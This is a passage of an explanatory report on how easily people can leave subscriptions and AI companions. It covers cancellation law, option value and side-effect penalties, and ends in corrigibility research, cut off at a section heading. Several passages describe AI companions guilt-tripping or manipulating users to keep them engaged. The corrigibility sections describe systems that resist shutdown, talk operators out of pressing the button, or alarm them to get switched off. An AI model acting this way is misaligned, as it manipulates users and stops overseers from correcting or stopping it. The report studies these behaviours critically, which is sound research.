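American regulators call a subscription that renews unless the customer cancels a "negative option", because the seller treats silence as consent. The FTC has regulated such offers since 1973, but its original rule covers only plans that announce each item before sending it, such as product-of-the-month clubs. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) cites an estimate that only 25 sellers were subject to that rule in 2024.

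Online subscriptions also fall under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which the FTC used in the Amazon Prime case. ROSCA requires "simple mechanisms" for stopping charges but does not require leaving to be as easy as joining. The FTC has to prove that a mechanism is not simple, and the Amazon case settled without a ruling on whether Amazon's was.

In October 2024, the FTC voted 3–2 for a much broader rule, which covered negative options in every medium and required a way to cancel "at least as easy to use" as the way the customer had joined. It also barred sellers from making customers talk to a chatbot to cancel if those customers had signed up without one. Holyoak, in *Dissenting Statement re Negative Option Rule*, objected that the new rule greatly expanded the old one. Yet after Republicans took control of the Commission in 2025, it defended the rule in court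 (Covington, *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule*, 2025).

The Eighth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, struck down the FTC's entire click-to-cancel rule on 8 July 2025, six days before the deadline for full compliance. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives if a rule would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. The agency skipped the analysis because it had estimated a smaller effect, but an administrative law judge later found that it would exceed the threshold. According to Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Voids FTC Click to Cancel Rule*, the appeals court said the FTC could then have reissued its proposal with the missing analysis. The court did not consider the objections to the rule's content, so its decision is not evidence that symmetry is a bad standard.

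The FTC has kept bringing cases under the older laws. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it started five cases over negative options, including one against Uber, and approved six settlements, including Amazon's. In July 2026, it filed a complaint against Genesis Tech, a network of apps. PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026) describes a $1.99 charge that turned into $45 a month and a cancel button that led nowhere. In October, the agency began returning more than $15.8 million to customers of Cleo AI, a cash advance app. *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers* (2026) reported that the case concerned misleading offers and obstructed cancellations.

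The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 with a request for comments. It asked for the average time people take to join and to cancel, as well as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The percentiles would be useful because an average can hide a large group of customers who spend an hour on the phone. The FTC had not announced a replacement rule by 2 October, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026).

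### New York City's rule

On 1 October 2026, New York became the first American city with a rule of this kind. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires businesses to let customers cancel as easily as they subscribed, and through the same medium. Businesses that accept sign-ups through several media must accept cancellations through all of them. Customers who joined in person, such as at a gym, must be able to cancel online.

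Requiring companies to let customers cancel through the same medium they used to sign up could have an odd result for AI companions. If a user upgraded to a paid plan by saying yes to her companion in a chat, the company would have to let her cancel in the chat too. She would then be asking the companion for permission to cancel, or at least feel as if she were. If the company also sold subscriptions on its website, she could avoid that conversation by cancelling there.

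A business can break the rule even if its sign-up and cancellation processes have the same number of steps. The rule prohibits hanging up on customers who call to cancel, hiding the cancellation instructions, misstating the consequences of cancelling and unreasonably delaying a request. The city does not have to prove that the business intended to trap anyone.

A business that breaks the rule owes the customer whatever it charged her after her first attempt to cancel. If our user pays $20 on the first of each month, gives up on a confusing cancellation page in mid-March and finally succeeds in mid-August, she would get back five payments, or $100. Proving that she tried in March would be difficult. The company's records would probably show the attempt, but she might have only her memory, so a screenshot could help her get the refund.

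Violators also face civil penalties of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later violation. These are small sums for a large company unless the city counts many violations.

The rule does little for customers who have forgotten they are paying. Businesses must send a reminder before an annual plan renews, but not before each renewal of an ordinary monthly plan. Monthly subscribers get a notice if the price goes up or if they started with a free trial longer than a month. The rule fully exempts some businesses, including banks, licensed alarm companies and businesses with a local government franchise.

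### Europe and Britain

The European Union requires a specific button instead of comparing two processes. Under Directive 2023/2673, companies that sell to consumers online have had to provide a withdrawal function since 19 June 2026. It must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and stay available for the whole withdrawal period, normally 14 days. The customer fills in and confirms a short statement, and the company sends her a dated acknowledgement, which is useful because EU law requires her to prove that she withdrew.

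A user of an AI companion is unlikely to know within 14 days whether she will want to leave, and the withdrawal function does not help her after that. The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive might, because it lists "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" to ending a contract among the signs of an aggressive practice, which is close to the idea of an imposed exit cost. But a barrier is illegal under the directive only if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change their decision.

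Germany goes further than the EU requires. Since July 2022, websites that sell subscriptions there have had to provide a cancellation button that works throughout the contract, and a customer can end the contract immediately if the button is missing. This may be why none of the eight German news sites in the study of cancellation processes required a phone call.

The European Commission plans to address subscriptions and manipulative design more broadly in a Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal creates no duties until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a final law, which usually takes years.

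Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, customers must be able to end a subscription in a straightforward way, without steps that are not reasonably necessary. This standard does not depend on how people joined, so a business could not justify a long cancellation process by adding screens to sign-up. The Act also requires regular reminders, including for monthly plans, which would help people who have forgotten they are paying. The government postponed the start of these subscription rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest.

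The British standard is the closest to a test of what a caring provider would do. Our user's nine-click cancellation included giving a reason and refusing both a discount and a one-month pause. None of these steps is necessary to end a contract, so the company would have trouble defending them as compulsory. The standard's weakness is that people can disagree about what is necessary, which makes it harder to apply than a comparison of three clicks with nine.

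### Businesses' objections

Opponents of the federal rule included advertisers, cable companies, newspapers and small businesses, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). They argued in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Custom Communications Inc. v. FTC* (2025) that the FTC was imposing "one-size-fits-all" requirements on more than a billion subscriptions, although Congress had already passed narrower laws for particular types of subscription.

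The FTC responds that existing laws form a patchwork. ROSCA applies only to online sales and another rule only to telemarketing, so a customer's protection depends on how she subscribed. Complaints about negative options rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Some of that increase could come from growth in subscriptions, so it doesn't prove that companies are behaving worse, but it does suggest that existing law hasn't solved the problem.

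Another objection, that subscriptions are good for customers, is a poor argument against easy cancellation, because customers who value uninterrupted service can keep it by doing nothing. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that subscriptions can lower transaction costs and prevent interruptions in service, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026). Those benefits are a good argument for allowing automatic renewal.

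The dispute over "save offers" is harder to settle. These are discounts and other benefits for customers who are trying to cancel. A customer leaving because of the price may welcome a discount, but every offer also adds something to read and refuse. Businesses feared that New York City's rule would discourage such offers, and the city changed the wording to make clear that the rule follows state law. A company may make an offer as long as it does not obstruct or unreasonably delay the cancellation.

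The FTC has asked for evidence on how many people accept save offers, how much they save and how much longer cancelling takes for those who refuse. As in the Prime case, it would also help to know whether the people who stay go on to use the service.

Businesses in New York also argued that the state already had a law requiring easy cancellation and that a city rule would cause confusion. The city replied that its rule largely matches state law but adds to the penalties, refunds and ways to cancel. It rejected telecommunications companies' request for an exemption because they could not name a federal law that already required them to offer easy cancellation.

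The rule's savings are uncertain, and the city estimates them at between $21.5 million and $162.5 million a year. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank that supported the rule, expects it to save residents at least 600,000 hours a year.

### Rules written for chatbots

Symmetry makes little sense for a conversation with an AI companion. Starting one takes a single message, and even a manipulative farewell may cost only one more. Starting a relationship may take months, but nobody would want a law that let a company make the break-up take as long. Laws on chatbots therefore use other standards:

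| Law | Whom it protects | What it requires when someone wants to leave | Is harm part of the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on human-like AI services | Users of services that offer continuing emotional interaction | A convenient exit, a prompt stop and no obstruction | No |
| Washington State's HB 2225 | Minors | Reasonable measures against simulated distress or guilt | No |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra protection for minors | Nothing specific | No |
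| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Everyone | Nothing specific | Yes |

### China's duty to stop

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the adopted text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), confirms that Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to leave and to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. Providers also may not obstruct the user's exit by continuing the interaction or by similar means.

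The draft published in December 2025 imposed the exit duty only on providers of emotional support services, according to Zhitong Finance's *Notice of the State Internet Information Office seeking public comments* (2025). The adopted article applies to every service that the measures cover. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures do not cover customer service, work assistants or educational tools without continuing emotional interaction.

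Article 19 requires no proof that the user suffered harm, that the provider meant to keep her or that she would have left sooner without the obstruction. An inspector could test compliance by asking to leave and observing the response. But the article leaves unclear what counts as asking. Someone who types "I should go to bed" may want the companion to stop at once, or she may want it to wish her goodnight. If a regulator treated every goodbye as a request to log off, even a kind reply could look like a violation. A sensible reading would allow a short farewell that does not invite an answer.

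Other articles address different obstacles to leaving, such as by requiring that users be able to copy and delete their chat records. A provider that closes its service must tell users in advance if it can. This notice might spare them some of the distress that teenagers reported when Character.AI restricted their access. The measures also ban services that psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions against their interests, and they forbid providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal.

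A provider can usually meet both its duty to stop when a user asks and its duty to intervene if her life is in danger. The measures require it to contact her guardian or emergency contact, which it can do after the conversation has ended.

The fines are low. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers users' life or health and causes harm. Regulators can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which would be a far greater threat to most companies.

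Providers must assess the safety of their services before launch and again when they reach a million registered users. The required topics include training data, crisis response and complaints, but the list does not mention exit by name. A company could therefore produce a thorough-looking assessment without testing whether its companion lets users leave.

### Washington's ban on guilt

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete the account. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because the rule covers simulated feelings, applying it doesn't require deciding whether a chatbot has real ones.

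The same part of the law covers pressure that begins long before a goodbye, as it often did in Chen and Hiniker's interviews. This pressure includes prompts to come back for emotional support, statements that discourage breaks, and replies designed to isolate a minor from family or friends.

One guilt-inducing reply doesn't prove a violation, because the law requires "reasonable measures", not perfect results. Whoever brings a case would have to show that the operator did too little to prevent such replies. Test results showing how often they occur would help. An operator could hardly call its measures reasonable if its companion gave such replies to half of all farewells, but one in 100,000 might be excusable.

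A case also requires showing that the operator knew the user was a minor or directed its chatbot at minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out their users' ages. The law does not protect adults from simulated guilt. They get only general safeguards, such as a notice, at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterward, that they are talking to an AI.

A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's consumer protection law, which the state's attorney general can enforce. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they were injured in their business or property. A teenager who felt too guilty to log off probably could not sue, but one who paid to keep the relationship going might be able to.

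### California and the EU AI Act

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with disclosure and suicide prevention. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the companion is not human. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. The law lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which is a stronger remedy for individuals than Washington's law provides, but it does not protect users' ability to leave.

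In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compares China's draft with the companion laws of California and New York. Xin argues that the American laws leave users to decide how far an artificial relationship should go and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. Washington's law does not fit this contrast well, because it bans ordinary emotional pressure that does not put anyone's life at risk.

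The EU AI Act has banned certain forms of manipulation since February 2025. An authority that wants to enforce the ban has to establish each link in a chain:

1. The AI system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These had the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She made a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
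4. The decision caused significant harm to her or someone else, or was reasonably likely to.

The baseline is therefore what the person would have decided without the manipulation, which nobody can observe directly. Experiments like those on farewells can estimate it for a group but cannot show what a particular user would have done. The ban applies no matter how easy it is to leave, so it can cover an AI companion that lies to its user but lets her cancel in one click. A cancellation page that is tedious but not manipulative does not violate the ban.

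A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Loneliness, the weakness that an AI companion is best placed to exploit, does not clearly fall into any of these categories.

### One farewell under four laws

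In the farewell experiments, the reply that promised "one more thing" kept people longest. Suppose an AI companion gives this reply to a 15-year-old whenever she says goodnight, and she stays for another minute or two each time.

In China, the reply would probably be illegal if her goodnight counted as a request to leave, because the companion kept talking. If the companion were playing her boyfriend, the provider would already have broken the ban on offering virtual partners to minors.

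Washington's ban on simulated distress would not cover the reply, because the companion expresses curiosity or excitement, not sadness. A lawyer could argue that the reply violates the clause on statements that discourage breaks, but the operator would answer that the companion never told the user not to take one. Legislators could cover such replies by banning any reply meant to delay a minor who has said she is leaving.

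California's law would not apply to the reply itself. Under the EU AI Act, one extra minute is very unlikely to count as significant harm. But harm can be cumulative under the Act, so an authority would have a better case if the girl regularly lost sleep and her schoolwork suffered. The authority would still have to show that the replies caused the harm.

Washington's restrictions on emotional pressure would not apply to a 35-year-old user, but China's exit duty would. An adult in Seattle whose AI companion claims to be heartbroken whenever she logs off therefore has less protection than one in Shanghai. She could still complain under general consumer law if the pressure was unfair or deceptive, but she would have to argue that without a rule that specifically covers the practice.

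It can also be unclear which company has to comply. One firm may train the language model, another may build the companion app, and a user may write the character. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise China's measures for not defining clearly enough who is subject to them, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. The app company is the natural choice to be responsible for exits, because it controls the log-off button and can check a reply before the user sees it. The model developer could reasonably be required to disclose how often its model's replies discourage users from leaving, so that the app company knows what to block.

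## Reversibility and the value of keeping options open

A law can guarantee that a user can leave an AI companion at any moment, but not that leaving will undo what happened while she was using it. Ease of exit is therefore different from reversibility, which depends on whether anyone can restore the earlier state.

Ease of exit and reversibility can each exist without the other. Suppose a user lets an AI assistant answer her email, and it tells her sister that the user never wants to see her again. The user can switch the assistant off with one click, but her sister has already read the message. Suppose another assistant only sorts her photographs. It keeps a copy of the original order, so the company could undo its work in a minute, but the user has a two-year contract that she cannot cancel.

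Reversibility also comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may grow there and look much the same, but its ecology will be different. Our user and her sister might likewise become close again without their relationship being quite what it was.

Every loss is strictly irreversible, because nobody gets time back, so Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, identifies two narrower meanings. One is the loss of flexibility that people may need once they know more. The other is the loss of something different in kind from anything that could replace it, such as a species. Economists have mostly studied the first, because they can put a price on it. A user who recreates her AI companion on another service and finds it isn't the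 same has arguably suffered the second.

### What an option is worth

The economic theory began with decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined irreversible choices. Henry's example is building a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners who preserve the forest now can still build the road later, but if they build now and then discover that the forest was valuable, they can't get it back.

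Planners who simply compare average benefits overlook this difference, and so make irreversible choices too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having made this mistake himself. He gives the value of keeping the choice open as:

option value = E[max(benefits of each choice)] − max(E[benefits of each choice])

E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. The first term is the expected value if a person chooses after learning how things turned out, and the second is the expected value if she has to choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, because after learning the outcome she can still make the choice she would have made beforehand.

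The same reasoning shows how much value an arrangement loses when it is harder to leave. Suppose an arrangement with an AI companion proves good for a user, worth +10, with probability 0.6, or bad, worth −10, with probability 0.4. She finds out which it is before the harm is done, and leaving a bad arrangement is worth −c to her. If c is below 10, she does better to leave than to stay, so the arrangement is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × c = 6 − 0.4c to her when she signs up. If she cannot leave, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

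A free exit is therefore worth 4 to her. Each unit of exit cost reduces that value by 0.4, because she has a 40% chance of incurring it. At a cost of 5, the whole arrangement is worth 4, and at a cost of 10 she is no better off than if she couldn't leave. Even users who end up happy with their companions faced this risk when they signed up.

An exit cost does more harm when people are less sure the product is good. If the arrangement had a 95% chance of being good, an exit cost of 5 would reduce its value by only 0.25 instead of 2. Evaluators should therefore worry most about exit costs when nobody yet knows how a product affects people, as with many AI companions.

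A test of exit should measure how hard it is to leave when the user discovers that the companion is bad for her. Suppose she would lose 1 by leaving in the first month and 8 by leaving after a year, because memories and habits build up. If she needs a year to discover the problem, the arrangement is worth 2.8 to her, but a tester who left in the first month would value it at 5.6. The European Union's 14-day right of withdrawal has the same weakness as this early test, because it can expire before a consumer discovers the problem.

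Fisher points out that an option to postpone a decision is valuable only if the person learns something and can still act on it. Suppose exit is free, but the companion hides its bad effects so well that only half the users who suffer them notice. The arrangement is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, the same as if all of those users noticed and each lost 5 by leaving. If none of them noticed, it would be worth 2, the same as having no exit.

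Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the planners decided about the forest. By contrast, someone wondering whether an AI companion would suit her can read about other people's experiences, but she will learn most by trying it. An easy exit lets her learn before committing herself, as waiting does for the planners. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that uncertainty favours waiting in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

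Some evidence suggests that people value the chance to learn before they commit. The OECD chapter describes a survey by Corrigan and colleagues, who asked 158 people about paying for cleaner water at a lake in Iowa. The implied cost of committing now, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was more than 75% of what they would pay on average. The sample was small, and paying for cleaner lake water is very different from using a chatbot, but the effect was large.

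### Penalties for irreversible side effects

AI researchers became interested in keeping options open because designers cannot list everything a system should avoid. If they reward a robot for carrying a box across a room quickly, it may knock over a vase that nobody thought to mention. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

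Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s falls short of s′ or differs from it, and β sets how much side effects matter.

A simple penalty would apply whenever the system could no longer return to the baseline. The penalty would be the same size whether the system broke one vase or a hundred. If a task required one irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, the system would face no further penalty for other irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

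Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty that grows with the damage. Relative reachability measures how much harder it has become to reach every possible state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of them. R(s; x) is 1 if the system is already in x, smaller if x takes more steps to reach, and 0 if x cannot be reached. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and gains in reachability do not reduce it.

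The choice of baseline causes problems. If the baseline is the starting state, a robot in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt saves it, collects the reward and puts it back to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But for a robot driving along a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so the robot gets no added penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. The exact calculation is also impractical outside tiny simulated worlds, because it covers every pair of states.

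Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses these formulas:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here, R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the system could achieve an additional goal i after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the system is. The additional goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in the experiments. Random goals work because a broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified.

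Turner and colleagues made the penalty count gains in ability as well as losses, because a system that avoided being switched off would gain ability, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. However, the penalty also discourages improvements. Comparing a single step can also miss delayed effects. A version that planned nine steps ahead passed all five of the researchers' tests, while one without planning failed the shutdown test. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language-model agents and note that the original offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often violations occur.

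The future-tasks approach starts from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want to do something else in the same place afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the system a bonus for leaving such tasks possible:

bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it would take from state s. Because γ is below 1, tasks that take fewer steps give more reward. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that.

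On its own, this bonus also rewards taking food away from a customer, since future tasks might need the food. The researchers therefore replaced Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), where s′ is the state that a default course of action, such as doing nothing, would have led to. The system then gets no bonus for making a task easier than it would have been by default. In a version that used a neural network to estimate the bonus, this change reduced interference in the sushi test from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. That version still caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest puzzle, compared with three without the bonus.

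The proof that this method removes the incentive to interfere covers only deterministic environments, and someone still has to choose the default and the list of tasks. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) concluded in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that penalties of this general kind still faced important unsolved problems.

### Applying the penalties to a person

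The researchers tested these methods in small grid worlds that did not model anyone's beliefs or attachments. To see what they imply for a person, suppose our user has three goals, and compare how many weeks each would take after a year with her companion and after a year without it:

| Goal | Without the companion | With the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Being close to her sister | 1 week | 10 weeks |
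| Singing in a choir | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Talking openly about her grief | 20 weeks | 5 weeks |

If each week of delay multiplies the value of a goal by 0.9, relative reachability gives a penalty of (0.9¹ − 0.9¹⁰) / 3, or about 0.18, because it counts only the damage to her relationship with her sister. If the three goals are equally likely future tasks, the version with a default also lowers the bonus by about 0.18, leaving aside β and D. The two methods create the same incentives in worlds without chance. Attainable utility preservation gives a scaled penalty of about 0.56, and nearly half of it comes from an improvement in her ability to talk about her grief. It is therefore a poor measure of harm to a person, though it may still be useful for controlling a robot.

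These calculations use the number of weeks the woman herself would need. The original formulas measure what the AI system can bring about, and using that measure here would be a serious mistake. If a companion could turn her against her sister and then talk her out of it, its influence would count as easily reversible, so the most skilful manipulator would get the lowest penalty.

All three methods also assume that someone is pursuing each goal as well as possible, so they measure ability and ignore desire. If the companion makes her stop wanting to see her sister but leaves her able to, the figure in the table stays at one week and the penalty is zero. An evaluator could include her wishes in the description of each state so that losing this one would count, but then losing the wish to go back to an abusive partner would count too.

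The problems with baselines also arise when the penalty applies to changes in a person's life. An AI companion penalised for any departure from the starting state would have a reason to talk its user out of having a child. If the baseline were instead her life without the companion, a companion that had helped her stop smoking could reduce its penalty by getting her to start again.

Comparing each message with saying nothing at that moment creates a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate in the later paper with a robot that leaves a door open. The wind will break a vase unless the robot closes the door. But the robot was already penalized for the vase when it opened the door, so closing the door brings no benefit. Similarly, a companion that planted a false belief last week would have no reason to correct it today. Silence is also a bad standard of comparison when a user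 is in crisis, because a harmful reply may look no worse than no reply.

The future-tasks approach avoids the open-door problem by simulating the default course of events from the beginning. To apply this to a person, an evaluator would have to estimate how her life would have gone without the companion, which is rarely possible for a single individual.

### Truths that nobody can unlearn

Some irreversible changes are harmless. Suppose a companion correctly tells our user that two of her medicines are dangerous together. She cannot go back to not knowing, and she has no reason to want to. If the states in the formula included what she knows, relative reachability would penalise the companion for telling her, because she can no longer reach the state in which she didn't know.

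Option value handles this case better. In the earlier example, a free exit was worth 4 only because the user found out whether the arrangement was good for her. Learning the truth makes options useful, so it would be odd to protect someone's options by keeping her ignorant.

For beliefs, it makes more sense to test whether a person could change her mind if the evidence changed. Our user would presumably give up her belief about the medicines if a pharmacist showed her it was wrong. But if the companion has convinced her that anyone who criticises it is jealous, her friends' objections will only confirm that belief. This is concerning even if she might one day abandon the belief, because the companion has taught her to dismiss the people most likely to correct her.

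Attachments are harder to test this way, because evidence does not refute them. An evaluator could check whether the user can still form and keep other relationships, but should not expect her to stop caring about the AI at will, since few people could do that with a friend.

### Endings that seem reversible

Keeping a way back can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a study that drew on roughly 800 Reddit posts, describes users who got stuck trying to repair a changed companion. One user described repeatedly loading saved conversations and letters into new systems, knowing that the companion would fail again, and called the cycle an addiction. Users who thought the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

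Two other users chose to leave, which the study linked to closure. One set strict rules against returning to the chat, sending a last message or looking for a replacement character. The other had realised with a companion's help that they were transgender, and left to live that life offline. Leaving hurt, but they had made the decision themselves and knew why.

The study does not show that finality caused the closure. People who choose to leave may already be readier to let go, and such endings were less common in the posts. It is also a study of what users believed. Some spent time trying to recover a companion that could not be brought back, and an option that nobody can exercise has no value.

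This is a better argument against false hope than against reversibility. If a company has permanently changed a companion, it should say so plainly. It could also set a date after which users who leave can no longer return, which would give them time to reconsider and still provide an ending.

The researchers also designed a cloud-shaped companion that has a limited life from the start and may suggest parting once the user has made progress with other people. This would prevent some confusion about whether the relationship is over. But a companion that decides when its user is ready to leave is still steering her, even if towards ending the relationship.

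### Institutions that cannot change course

Hospitals, schools and governments can also become stuck with an AI system, and the people who depend on them usually have no say in the contract. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) uses "retained option value" to mean an institution's practical ability to change course after committing resources. The institution might modify the system, move to another supplier, replace one component, return to a simpler process, or stop using AI while keeping the service running. Tran does not try to calculate this value.

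An institution can have a legal right to leave and still be unable to use it. A public body that wants to change its cloud provider may have to rewrite software, transfer large amounts of data, replace its security systems and retrain staff, all without interrupting an essential service. Choosing a domestic supplier does not necessarily make this easier.

Tran imagines two hospitals. In the first, an oversight committee can suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without it. In the second, switching to another system would be technically easy, but nobody is obliged to consider evidence that the current one is failing. Using the values from the earlier example, both arrangements are worth 2. The first hospital can learn that its system is bad but would lose 10 or more by giving it up, while the second could switch easily but never acts on what its staff know.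 Making it easier to switch would help only the first hospital.

Keeping an exit usable also costs money. A hospital may have to pay for staff who can work without the system, for compatible software and for practice runs. In the example, suppose these measures cost 1 and reduce the exit cost from 8 to 2. With a 40% chance of a bad system, they raise the value of the arrangement by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, a net gain of 1.4. If the chance were only 10%, they would raise it by 0.6, which is less than they cost. The calculation should include harm to patients, which a hospital's accounts may leave out.

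A termination clause or a list of other suppliers is weak evidence that an institution could leave. Tran gives more weight to a tested transfer of data, a funded plan for keeping the service running and staff who still have the necessary skills. Whether the institution has ever switched matters less. It may stay because the system works well, or leave because of a budget cut unrelated to the system's faults.

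## Corrigibility and the power to stop or change an AI system

A hospital with trained staff and portable records can manage without its AI system, but it also needs the system to stop when someone switches it off. For the operator, whoever is in charge of running the system, shutting it down or correcting it is equivalent to leaving. A corrigible system lets people do this without resisting or manipulating them.

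Research on corrigibility began with worries about future systems much more capable than a companion app. It matters for the ease-of-exit test because it addresses the possibility that a system can influence whether a person tries to stop it, a problem that a cancellation page doesn't raise.

### What a corrigible system does

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions. A corrigible system:

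1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tells the programmers
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

Without the ban on manipulation, a system could leave its shutdown button working but persuade the programmers that they had no reason to press it. The last condition matters for assistants that delegate. If our user's assistant has set up another program to book her holiday, that program may keep spending her money after she switches off the assistant.

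Soares and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives a system reasons to break these conditions, even if the system has no survival instinct. It will usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running and keeps the goal. This is true even if it can tell that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it evaluates the proposed change by the goal it has now.

Programmers could add a penalty for deception, but the system would still benefit if they wrongly believed that it had the right goal. The penalty would give it a reason to look for ways to influence them that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Washington's ban on simulated distress has a similar weakness, since it doesn't cover the promise of "one more thing".

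### Rewarding a system for shutting down

Programmers could also reward the system for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. In an invented example, a system earns 10 from its task if it keeps running, and its operators have a 50% chance of pressing the button. It can talk them out of it, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Either takes effort that reduces what it earns from the task to 9. These are its expected rewards:

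| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the operators alone | Talks them out of it | Alarms them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the system does best by talking the operators out of pressing the shutdown button. If the reward is too high, the system does best by behaving badly enough to make them press it. It leaves the decision to them only when shutting down is worth about as much as continuing.

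A method called utility indifference keeps the two values equal by adjusting the reward as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues found that this removes the incentive to spend resources on such manipulation but creates other problems. The system acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up even a little reward to make sure new machines it builds also respond to the button. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that the system also has no reason to make sure its operators know enough to give the right instruction.

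The method can even lead a system to press its own shutdown button. Suppose the system will earn 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Because the system ignores the possibility of a press, it then values the toss at 10, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal so far met all their requirements for safe shutdown.

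### The off-switch game

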